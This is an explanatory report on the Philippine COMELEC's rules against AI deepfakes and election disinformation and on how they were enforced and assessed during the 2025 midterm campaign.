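Suppose that on 1 May 2025, eleven days before the election, an anonymous TikTok account posts a deepfake of the mayoral candidate's rival taking a bribe. This falls under the third prohibited act. The Task Force must preserve evidence and check the report. COMELEC did not specify how certain it had to be that a video was fake.

The next step is a show-cause order, a formal demand that someone explain why a complaint should not be filed against them. The Task Force can address it to the "alleged perpetrator", but it first has to find out who that is. The resolution gave it no power of its own to make a platform reveal a user's identity, so it would need help from the police or the NBI. It could send the order to the candidate who benefits, but that candidate may have no traceable link to the account. The Task Force also needs someone to accuse in the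 following step, an election-offence complaint, which it files with COMELEC's Law Department. The department's director co-chairs the Task Force.

The Task Force can ask a platform to remove content or an account without knowing who the author is. In its takedown request, it must state which provision the post violates, list the exact web addresses and include the name and signature of an authorised official. It must also find and list any copies uploaded by other users. If the platform refuses, the Task Force can refer the matter to other agencies. The resolution set no deadline for platforms here either, so Garcia's hope of same-day removal depended on their cooperation.

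The Manila Bulletin column *Comelec resolution on false amplifiers a double edged sword* warned that COMELEC could mistake genuine accounts for fake ones.

The rival can't count on an official correction. The resolution required the Task Force to debunk fake news immediately, but only when it concerned COMELEC, the election system or the electoral process. The Congress of the Philippines' *Fair Election Act* (2001) gives candidates a right to reply to published charges, but the duty to print or air the reply falls on newspapers, television and radio.

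### The legal basis

COMELEC based the punishment for the six acts on Section 261(z)(11) of the Omnibus Election Code, the false-reports offence. It applies to anyone who, to disrupt an election or confuse voters, spreads "false and alarming reports or information" or circulates false orders or messages about ballot printing, a postponement, a change of polling place or "the general conduct of the election". The penalty is one to six years in prison, according to Rappler. A conviction also brings a permanent ban from public office and loss of the right to vote, as Aning (2024) reported in *Comelec asked*.

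It is unclear whether this offence covers lies about candidates. If the list that begins with ballot printing applies only to false orders and messages, an alarming report could be about anything, including a candidate taking a bribe. If the list applies to alarming reports too, the offence covers only lies about how the election is run.

The election lawyer Romulo Macalintal took a broad view in 2016, saying in GMA News' *Online ‘trolls’ may be violating Election Code, lawyer says* that it was an offence to invent gossip or untrue news that would harm the public or the election. COMELEC's earlier warnings fit the narrow reading. In 2016 it threatened to prosecute voters who made false claims of fraud. GMA News' *Spreading fake news on polls, an election offense punishable by imprisonment* reports that, before a later midterm, COMELEC's spokesman invoked the offence against rumours that politicians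 had bribed election officials and that hidden code would add votes at 3 p.m.

A prosecutor would probably be safer assuming the narrow reading, because courts normally resolve doubts about a criminal law in favour of the accused. Even under the broad reading, a prosecutor would have to show that the report was alarming and that its author meant to disrupt the election or confuse voters. Many deepfakes of candidates would count as alarming, but intent would be harder to prove because the author could claim to have been trying to change votes, as all campaigners do.

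COMELEC could not remove these conditions by resolution, because only Congress can create a crime. Its wide definition of misinformation therefore does not make an honest mistake criminal under a statute that requires a harmful purpose. COMELEC seems to have recognised some limit, since it wrote that the six acts "may constitute" the offence. The definition has more practical effect on takedown requests, which the Task Force can send without first proving a crime in court.

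The legal basis for charging candidates and parties is firmer. Congress made it an election offence to break the rules that COMELEC issues to implement the *Fair Election Act*, and COMELEC cited this power in the preamble to Resolution 11064. It had used the same power in 2005, when it found probable cause to charge the politician Alvin Garcia with violating both the Act and its implementing rules, as the Supreme Court of the Philippines recounted in *Alvin B. Garcia vs. Commission on Elections and Tomas R. Osmeña*. A candidate who omitted an AI label could plausibly face a similar charge, even if the video contained nothing false. However, COMELEC expressly tied the six prohibited acts to the false-reports offence and did not state which offence a missing label would be.

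This second basis does not extend to private citizens. During the 2022 campaign, COMELEC removed oversized posters for Leni Robredo from private property. In *St. Anthony College of Roxas City, Inc. vs. Commission on Elections* (2023), the Supreme Court of the Philippines declared the removals unconstitutional, holding that the relevant parts of the Act and COMELEC's rules under it applied only to candidates and parties. Because the case concerned posters on people's own land, part of the reasoning does not carry over to accounts on a company's platform, but the holding on who the Act covers does.

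### The dispute over supporters' accounts

Eleven months after that ruling, COMELEC nevertheless told private citizens to register their accounts. The original resolution covered accounts that "any person or entity" used primarily to promote or defeat a candidate. Owners had to submit the same kind of notarised affidavit as candidates, and the Task Force could seek the removal of unregistered accounts. Aning noted that it was unclear whether the rule covered the millions of Filipinos who used existing accounts to support or oppose someone.

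The Makabayan bloc, a left-wing coalition with members in Congress, wrote to COMELEC on 30 October 2024 to object to the rules. It supported action against disinformation but called the rules overbroad and vague, according to ABS-CBN News' *Makabayan bloc asks Comelec to clarify new social media guidelines* (2024). Daily Tribune's *Comelec urged to clarify social media guidelines for 2025 polls* (2024) reported that users feared COMELEC might treat their posts as disinformation and have their accounts blocked.

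Kontra Daya, an election watchdog, wanted COMELEC to repeal the whole resolution. It called the rules "censorship in the guise of fighting fake news" and feared officials would use them against critics, satire and parody. Its convener, journalism professor Danilo Arao, preferred self-regulation and media literacy lessons. He rejected amendments because he considered the resolution "fundamentally flawed" (*Watchdog urges Comelec to junk order setting social media use in campaigns*, 2024).

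Garcia defended registration mainly as a way to track campaign spending, including the large sums that influencers earned. He also cited the threat of foreign interference. In Cabalza's *Comelec justifies regulation of poll materials online* (2024), he promised that COMELEC would not interfere with the content of online campaigns and said that people who had done nothing wrong should not be afraid to register. That promise is hard to reconcile with rules that let the Task Force seek the removal of posts it judged false.

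On 5 November, Garcia met Antonio Tinio, a former Makabayan lawmaker, and promised to ask the other commissioners to drop the registration requirement for private accounts. Tinio said Garcia had conceded that it was an overreach, according to Manalo (2024), in *Comelec amends rule on social media accounts registration*. COMELEC adopted Resolution 11064-A on 13 November, citing freedom of expression, as Patinio reported in *Comelec registration not required for private online accounts*. After that, only candidates and parties had to register their official accounts. The amendment also removed the affidavit requirement for private citizens and the sanctions for not registering, according to GMA News' *Comelec removes mandatory socmed registration for private individuals campaigning for Eleksyon 2025* (2024).

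This change answered the objection about registration, but the accounts that still had to register were the ones least likely to hide who ran them. Hired influencers no longer had to declare their pages. Covert operators would probably not have declared theirs anyway, but COMELEC lost a simple ground for acting against those who didn't. Its December campaign rules did treat posts that people were paid to make as political advertising, which had to carry a notice naming the payer.

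Private citizens also remained subject to more of the resolution than some reports suggested. NDV Law noted that the amendment left the disclosure rules and the six prohibited acts unchanged. A private person who made or shared a deepfake to spread false information could therefore still face a show-cause order, a complaint and a takedown request. *Comelec drops social media registration rule for candidates' supporters* (Chi, 2024) reported that COMELEC could no longer request the removal of private campaigners' posts, but this was correct only for accounts whose sole fault was a failure to register. The Task Force could still monitor unregistered accounts, and distributors still had an unclear duty to make sure that AI-made election media carried a label.

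## How the rules worked in the 2025 campaign

The 2025 midterm campaign was the first test of Resolution 11064. The campaign opened on 11 February for the Senate and the party-lists, the groups that compete nationally for 63 of the 317 seats in the House of Representatives. Over the next three months, fact-checkers found AI fakes of politicians, celebrities and newsreaders, but they found more than twice as many cheapfakes.

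### What fact-checkers found

Gonzales and Chua (2025), in *AI fakery rises, but cheapfakes still rule the race*, reviewed the work of partners in Tsek.ph, a coalition of newsrooms, universities and civil society groups that checks election claims, from 11 February to 10 May. They counted 35 distinct claims that relied on altered material, of which 11 were likely deepfakes and 24 were cheapfakes. Ten of the deepfakes had manipulated audio and nine had manipulated video. Some of the deepfakes used the faces of trusted people to promote scams or dubious products and had little to do with the vote.

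One of the political deepfakes began as a joke. On 27 April the first lady, Liza Araneta-Marcos, posted a photograph of herself in Rome, where she had attended the Pope's funeral. The next day a YouTube channel published an altered version in which she danced. It was tagged #ai and #funny and drew 59,561 views. On 1 May a TikTok user put the dance into a campaign video for the ten Senate candidates whom Rodrigo Duterte had endorsed, according to Tsek.ph's *AI-manipulated Liza Marcos video misused to promote Duterte candidates*. In that video, the President's wife appeared to support his rivals. The #ai tag was in the YouTube caption, which isn't copied when someone reuses the clip.

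In another video, someone used Pippit, a video-generation tool, to make a Western-looking avatar of an invented person endorse Apollo Quiboloy, a detained religious leader who was running for the Senate with Duterte's support.

Some cheapfakes showed false endorsements. Vice Ganda, a popular television host, had endorsed the Senate candidate Benhur Abalos, and several videos reused the footage to show the host supporting 12 other Senate candidates instead. An edited image showed Vico Sotto, the mayor of Pasig City, endorsing his own opponent.

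The count does not show how common either kind of fake was. Fact-checkers can count only what they notice and then choose and have time to check, and they probably miss more in private groups and regional languages. They may also miss a convincing deepfake more easily than a clumsy edit. Each distinct claim counts once, however many people saw it. The count also does not measure any effect on votes, which would require evidence of who saw a fake, believed it and then voted differently. It does support the narrower conclusion that people could still deceive voters without AI in 2025.

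### Registration

The requirement that candidates register their accounts was the easiest of the new rules to check, and many candidates and party-lists had not complied when the campaign began. *Comelec eyes shutdown of unregistered socmed campaigners* (Aning, 2025) reported that 29 of the 66 Senate candidates and 85 of the 155 party-lists had complied, according to a COMELEC list dated 7 February, eight weeks after the deadline. Four more candidates and 12 more party-lists had filed incomplete or inconsistent papers. Ten of the 29 compliant candidates came from the Makabayan coalition, whose leaders had objected to the rules the previous autumn.

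COMELEC told the others to take down their campaign accounts, or platforms and police would do it at the Task Force's request. At least three candidates said nobody had officially informed them. Full enforcement would have removed the official pages of more than half the Senate candidates. No shutdown on that scale appears to have followed, and COMELEC does not seem to have published a later total or any total for local candidates.

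### France Castro and the red-tagging videos

In February 2025 COMELEC added Resolution 11116, its guidelines against discrimination in campaigns. The guidelines made red-tagging an election offence. Red-tagging means publicly labelling a person or group as communist rebels or their supporters, and left-wing candidates in the Philippines have long been its main targets. Complainants did not have to show that anyone had used AI.

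France Castro, a congresswoman running for the Senate with the Makabayan coalition, soon tried to use the rules. On 6 March a Facebook page posing as the coalition's published an AI-generated video that linked her to the New People's Army, the communist rebel force. Castro wrote to Garcia, COMELEC's chairman, on 11 March. According to GMA News' *Castro asks Comelec, DICT to take down deepfake videos linking her* (2025), she said complaints to the platforms had not been enough and the page had published at least three more posts the day before. She asked COMELEC to have Meta remove the video and disable the account, and to work with the police, the NBI and the DICT to investigate similar accounts. Garcia replied that COMELEC was "very much willing to assist". What COMELEC then did about the page is not publicly known.

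On the day Castro wrote her letter, a different page, Gabay, posted a deepfake of her and other Makabayan candidates dancing, leaping and boxing, and called them rebel recruiters. According to Tsek.ph's *AI-aided red-tagging on the rise*, Gabay had published 44 Facebook videos by 14 April and had opened accounts on four other platforms. Another page reposted much of its material.

One of the people in the Gabay video was Sarah Jane Elago, the first nominee of the Gabriela party-list. In the results as of July 2025, Gabriela was 4,523 votes short of the last group to win a seat. A very small effect on the vote could therefore have changed that outcome, but nobody measured whether the video had one.

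COMELEC did enforce other parts of its rules on speech. It sent several candidates show-cause orders for sexist remarks and disqualified one House candidate, according to the EU Election Observation Mission's *Philippines 2025 Final Report* (2025). COMELEC could identify and summon these candidates, whereas the people behind the red-tagging pages were anonymous.

### The Ang Probinsyano advertisement

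The party-list Ang Probinsyano advertised with AI-generated video, and anonymity was not an obstacle in its case. On 27 March, a Facebook page called Pinoy Time Traveler posted an advertisement for the group showing a construction worker in a cap with the group's ballot number. The page's administrator told FactRakers, a student fact-checking project at the University of the Philippines, that AI had produced the video and none of the people in it were real.

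The Facebook post carried an AI label, but Tsek.ph reported that the students found the video itself did not meet COMELEC's requirement for written and spoken notices. Two other AI videos from the same page had written notices but no spoken ones. The party-list reposted both on its own page, and these reposts look like the clearer breach because COMELEC had made candidates and parties responsible for labelling.

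The harm was slight, since the March video had about 15,000 views across three platforms and Facebook users could see that it was AI-generated. But COMELEC had written its disclosure rule for ordinary cases much like this one, with a known party, a known producer and an admission that AI was involved. No show-cause order or complaint appears to have followed. Ang Probinsyano narrowly missed a seat in the initial results.

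### The complaint against Jeryll Respicio

COMELEC was much firmer with Jeryll Harold Respicio, a candidate who spoke under his own name and whose claims did not depend on AI. Respicio, a lawyer and accountant, was running for vice-mayor of Reina Mercedes, a town in Isabela province. In January 2025 he published a Facebook video claiming that hidden programs could override the new vote-counting machines, and he staged a demonstration.

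The Task Force filed a criminal complaint with prosecutors in Manila. Garcia announced that it would also seek Respicio's disqualification, his disbarment and the loss of his accountant's licence, according to GMA News' *Comelec files cybercrime complaint vs Isabela vice mayoral bet*. He said the Task Force would do the same whenever someone spread false information about a candidate, a party-list or a voter.

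Garcia and Respicio also disagreed about the security of the voting machines. Garcia said that each machine prints its results before transmitting them, so people at the polling place would already know the count and notice any change. Respicio had described a machine that someone connects to the internet before it prints. Garcia's answer works only if election staff follow the procedure, but Respicio's video did not show that anyone could break into a real machine on election day.

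The EU observers called the case against Respicio cyber libel, but the article they cite is the penal code's ban on unlawful publication, which the broadcasters' association had also invoked over the fake Marcos audio. COMELEC therefore used general criminal law and did not need to rely on the false-reports offence. Respicio won the vote, but COMELEC suspended his proclamation as vice-mayor. No court ruling on the complaint appears to have been reported. The EU observers cited the case as an example of COMELEC answering doubts about the election "either dismissively, or punitively".

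Respicio's case probably differed from Ang Probinsyano's because he had attacked the counting system. COMELEC had been threatening people over that kind of claim for years before it wrote any rules on AI. How easy he was to find doesn't explain the difference, because Ang Probinsyano was easy to find too.

### The monitoring centre

In the last week of the campaign, the government opened a round-the-clock Threat Monitoring Center in Quezon City. Manila Bulletin's *24/7 disinformation war room launched ahead of midterm polls* (2025) reported its launch on 6 May, and officials held a ceremony there on 9 May, three days before the vote. A DICT official said it took two days to set up, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Comelec, CICC launch ‘war room’ against poll threats* (2025). Government analysts were to work there alongside police, fact-checkers, platforms and civil society groups.

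The centre's staff would collect reports, decide whether a post was false and broke the rules, and send the platform a takedown request. *24/7 threat monitoring center launched vs. online disinformation* (Dela Cruz, 2025) reported official claims that software would detect AI-generated content within minutes and staff would deal with reports of vote-buying within an hour. Commissioner Nelson Celis promised to leave posts alone if they did not violate the rules. He advised troll farms, groups paid to run fake accounts, to go into hiding because COMELEC had tools to trace where posts came from.

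Officials do not appear to have published results that would test these claims. Detection tools can score a clip within minutes, but they had disagreed about earlier clips of Marcos, so a fast score could be wrong. The centre also came too late for Castro's complaint and most of the other fakes described here. It was better placed to deal with election-day rumours, such as the false claim that people without a national ID could not vote.

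### Takedowns and missing totals

The best figures on removals come from the EU observers. During the campaign, COMELEC sent Meta 1,326 removal requests, and Meta approved 94 per cent of them within 24 hours. Garcia had complained in 2024 that removals sometimes took months, so he seems to have largely got the speed he wanted on Facebook and Instagram. The percentage covers only posts COMELEC had found and reported. It doesn't show whether the posts were false, how many people had already seen them, or how many copies remained.

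TikTok removed 4,100 posts between 7 and 12 May for violating its own policies. Some of these removals may have been unrelated to COMELEC. Neither company's total separates AI-generated material from other content.

COMELEC kept detailed counts of other offences. It sent 11,421 notices about unlawful campaign materials, took down 711,193 posters and tarpaulins, and issued more than 200 show-cause orders over vote-buying or the partisan distribution of government aid. There appear to be no comparable published totals for show-cause orders over missing AI labels, deepfakes or false news, or for the resulting complaints and convictions. There also seems to be no public list of the posts platforms removed at COMELEC's request. Without one, outsiders cannot check whether the Task Force treated the administration's supporters and critics alike.

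### Competing assessments

Bacelonia's *Comelec flags surge in disinformation, assures system still secure* reports that on 5 May Garcia warned of a "massive and coordinated" disinformation campaign against the election. In July the EU observers concluded that disinformation had a limited impact on the online campaign. They partly credited the Task Force, which had worked with 24 organisations, and Meta, which had introduced a new AI model to detect violations and paid for more fact-checking.

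This finding carries some weight because the mission was independent and examined a lot of material. Between 28 March and 11 May, its monitors assessed 99,642 posts and judged 51,829 to be about the election. But they followed 2,305 selected accounts, generally with at least 3,000 followers, and about 85 per cent of these belonged to candidates and parties. Operation High Five's commenters, who had few or no followers, would not have qualified. The monitoring also began after Duterte's arrest and Castro's complaint. It was a good way to study how politicians campaigned in public, but was poorly suited to finding anonymous deepfakes.

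To support its conclusion, the mission also noted that VERA Files and Rappler had reviewed only 57 election-related posts during the campaign. Like the Tsek.ph count, this number could be low because there was little false content or because there were few fact-checkers. The observers had no comparable data from an earlier campaign, so they could not separate the effect of COMELEC's rules from the effect of what the platforms did on their own.

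The mission was more cautious about paid operations. Its social media analyst, Lukasz Widla-Domaradzki, said that coordinated fake activity was "very hard to find" and that the full picture was beyond the mission's scope (Chi, 2025, *Disinformation had ‘limited impact’ on polls*). His team did find candidates who had inflated their follower counts, in some cases by more than a million within 44 days. One city council candidate then averaged about ten times as many impressions per post. The mission noted that inflating follower counts was not illegal.

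*Chasing the Wind?* (Lanuza, Sanchez and Berizo, 2026), a study from the Sigla Research Center in the Philippines, examined how national propaganda changes when local campaigns adopt it, which the EU monitors were likely to miss. It drew on six months of online and in-person fieldwork, with case studies in Laoag City in the north and Cebu City in the centre of the country. In some regions, the researchers found groups of local influencers who worked without a PR firm, shared out jobs among themselves and helped to set prices. They also found campaigns using AI to target voters while regulators struggled to keep up.

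Fieldwork of this kind can show how people organise and adapt their messages, but not how much AI content circulated across the country. Lanuza and colleagues accept that quantitative methods are better for measuring scale. Their findings are compatible with those of the EU observers, because a campaign can have few viral deepfakes on prominent pages while many local operators use AI in their daily work.

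An earlier Sigla study found that fakes could help keep an old story circulating. Pro-Duterte influencers surrounded the 2024 "polvoron" video with AI-generated clips, parody songs and memes, according to PressOne.PH's *Disinformation drives 2025 midterm election narratives*, and the drug allegation persisted although fact-checkers had rejected the video. Removing a single post would do little to stop a story that people keep retelling in new forms.

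Arizona State University's *Country Profile* (2026), which International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, wrote in partnership with COMELEC, gives the most enthusiastic account of the rules. It describes a "Philippine model" that election authorities in the Maldives and Bangladesh have consulted. It also credits near real-time monitoring with significantly reducing the spread of harmful narratives, but offers no measurements. Its information came mainly from interviews with election officials about their own work. The profile is weak evidence that Resolution 11064 worked, though it is good evidence that other countries took an interest in it. It also traces the rules to a rapid spread of AI-generated content in the 2022 election, a claim that does not match the research on that campaign.

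### The debate after the vote

In June 2025, days after the prohibitions in Resolution 11064 lapsed, Senator dela Rosa shared an AI-generated video of students who opposed Vice-President Sara Duterte's impeachment. Dela Rosa, who as a senator was due to help judge her at trial, added that even children understood what was happening and told his opponents to listen. The Global Filipino Magazine's *Senator Dela Rosa draws flak for sharing AI-generated pro-Duterte video* reported that his post drew more than 11,000 reactions and 1,200 shares before a technology page pointed out that the students were not real.

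Sebastian Duterte deleted his copy of the video, but his sister saw nothing wrong with sharing an AI video that supported her, according to Explained PH's *Dela Rosa spreads AI-flagged content backing VP Sara; draws public backlash* (2025). Her defence has some merit, since people have long used actors and cartoons to make political arguments. It is weaker when viewers mistake invented students for real ones, because the video then also gives them false evidence of what young Filipinos think. Even during the campaign, COMELEC's prohibitions would probably not have covered the video, because it concerned an impeachment rather than a candidate.

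Daily Guardian's *Voter Reform Key to Defeating Disinformation* reported that, in a Philippine Public Opinion Monitor poll before the election, more than 60 per cent were deeply concerned about false information on candidates and elections. Three in four still believed they had access to accurate information. The reported results cover false information of every kind and don't measure concern about AI specifically.

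Politicians had already begun to discuss stricter laws. Three committees of the House of Representatives held a joint inquiry to look for ways to regulate platforms, according to VERA Files' *Newsrooms reinforce fight vs disinfo with AI tools*. At the opening of the monitoring centre, the President's communications secretary, Jay Ruiz, said the government was studying heavier penalties. He wanted a stronger cybercrime law and government regulation of platforms that would not regulate themselves.

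Lanuza and colleagues explain why such proposals meet resistance. They call it "legislative opportunism" when politicians exploit alarm about fake news to gain control over online speech. A law against false news lets officials decide what is false, and governments elsewhere in Southeast Asia have used such laws to punish critics. The researchers accuse Marcos's allies in Congress of using hearings for a witch hunt against pro-Duterte influencers. They add that punishing the people who post leaves out the politicians and PR firms who hire them. The objection to letting officials decide what is false is strongest against laws that punish falsehood and weaker against a duty to disclose who paid for a post, which would not require officials to judge whether the post was true.

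The EU observers also wanted Congress to act, but their concern was that COMELEC had come close to making law by resolution, which left its rules open to challenge in court. They recommended one consistent election code, proportionate penalties and an end to prison sentences for defamation. COMELEC replied that new legislation and a larger budget were the key to addressing the mission's concerns, GMA News reported.

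Celis had told troll farms to hide because COMELEC could trace them, but in May 2026 the NBI's director, Melvin Matibag, said that his bureau had "no legal basis or legal cover" for pursuing them as organised operations and would probably propose a bill (Escosio, 2026, *NBI seeks law vs troll farms, AI deepfakes*). With Meta's help, the NBI had removed more than 2,000 fake accounts since he took office, and some of the people behind them faced charges or investigation. But the cybercrime law worked best against financial and romance scams.
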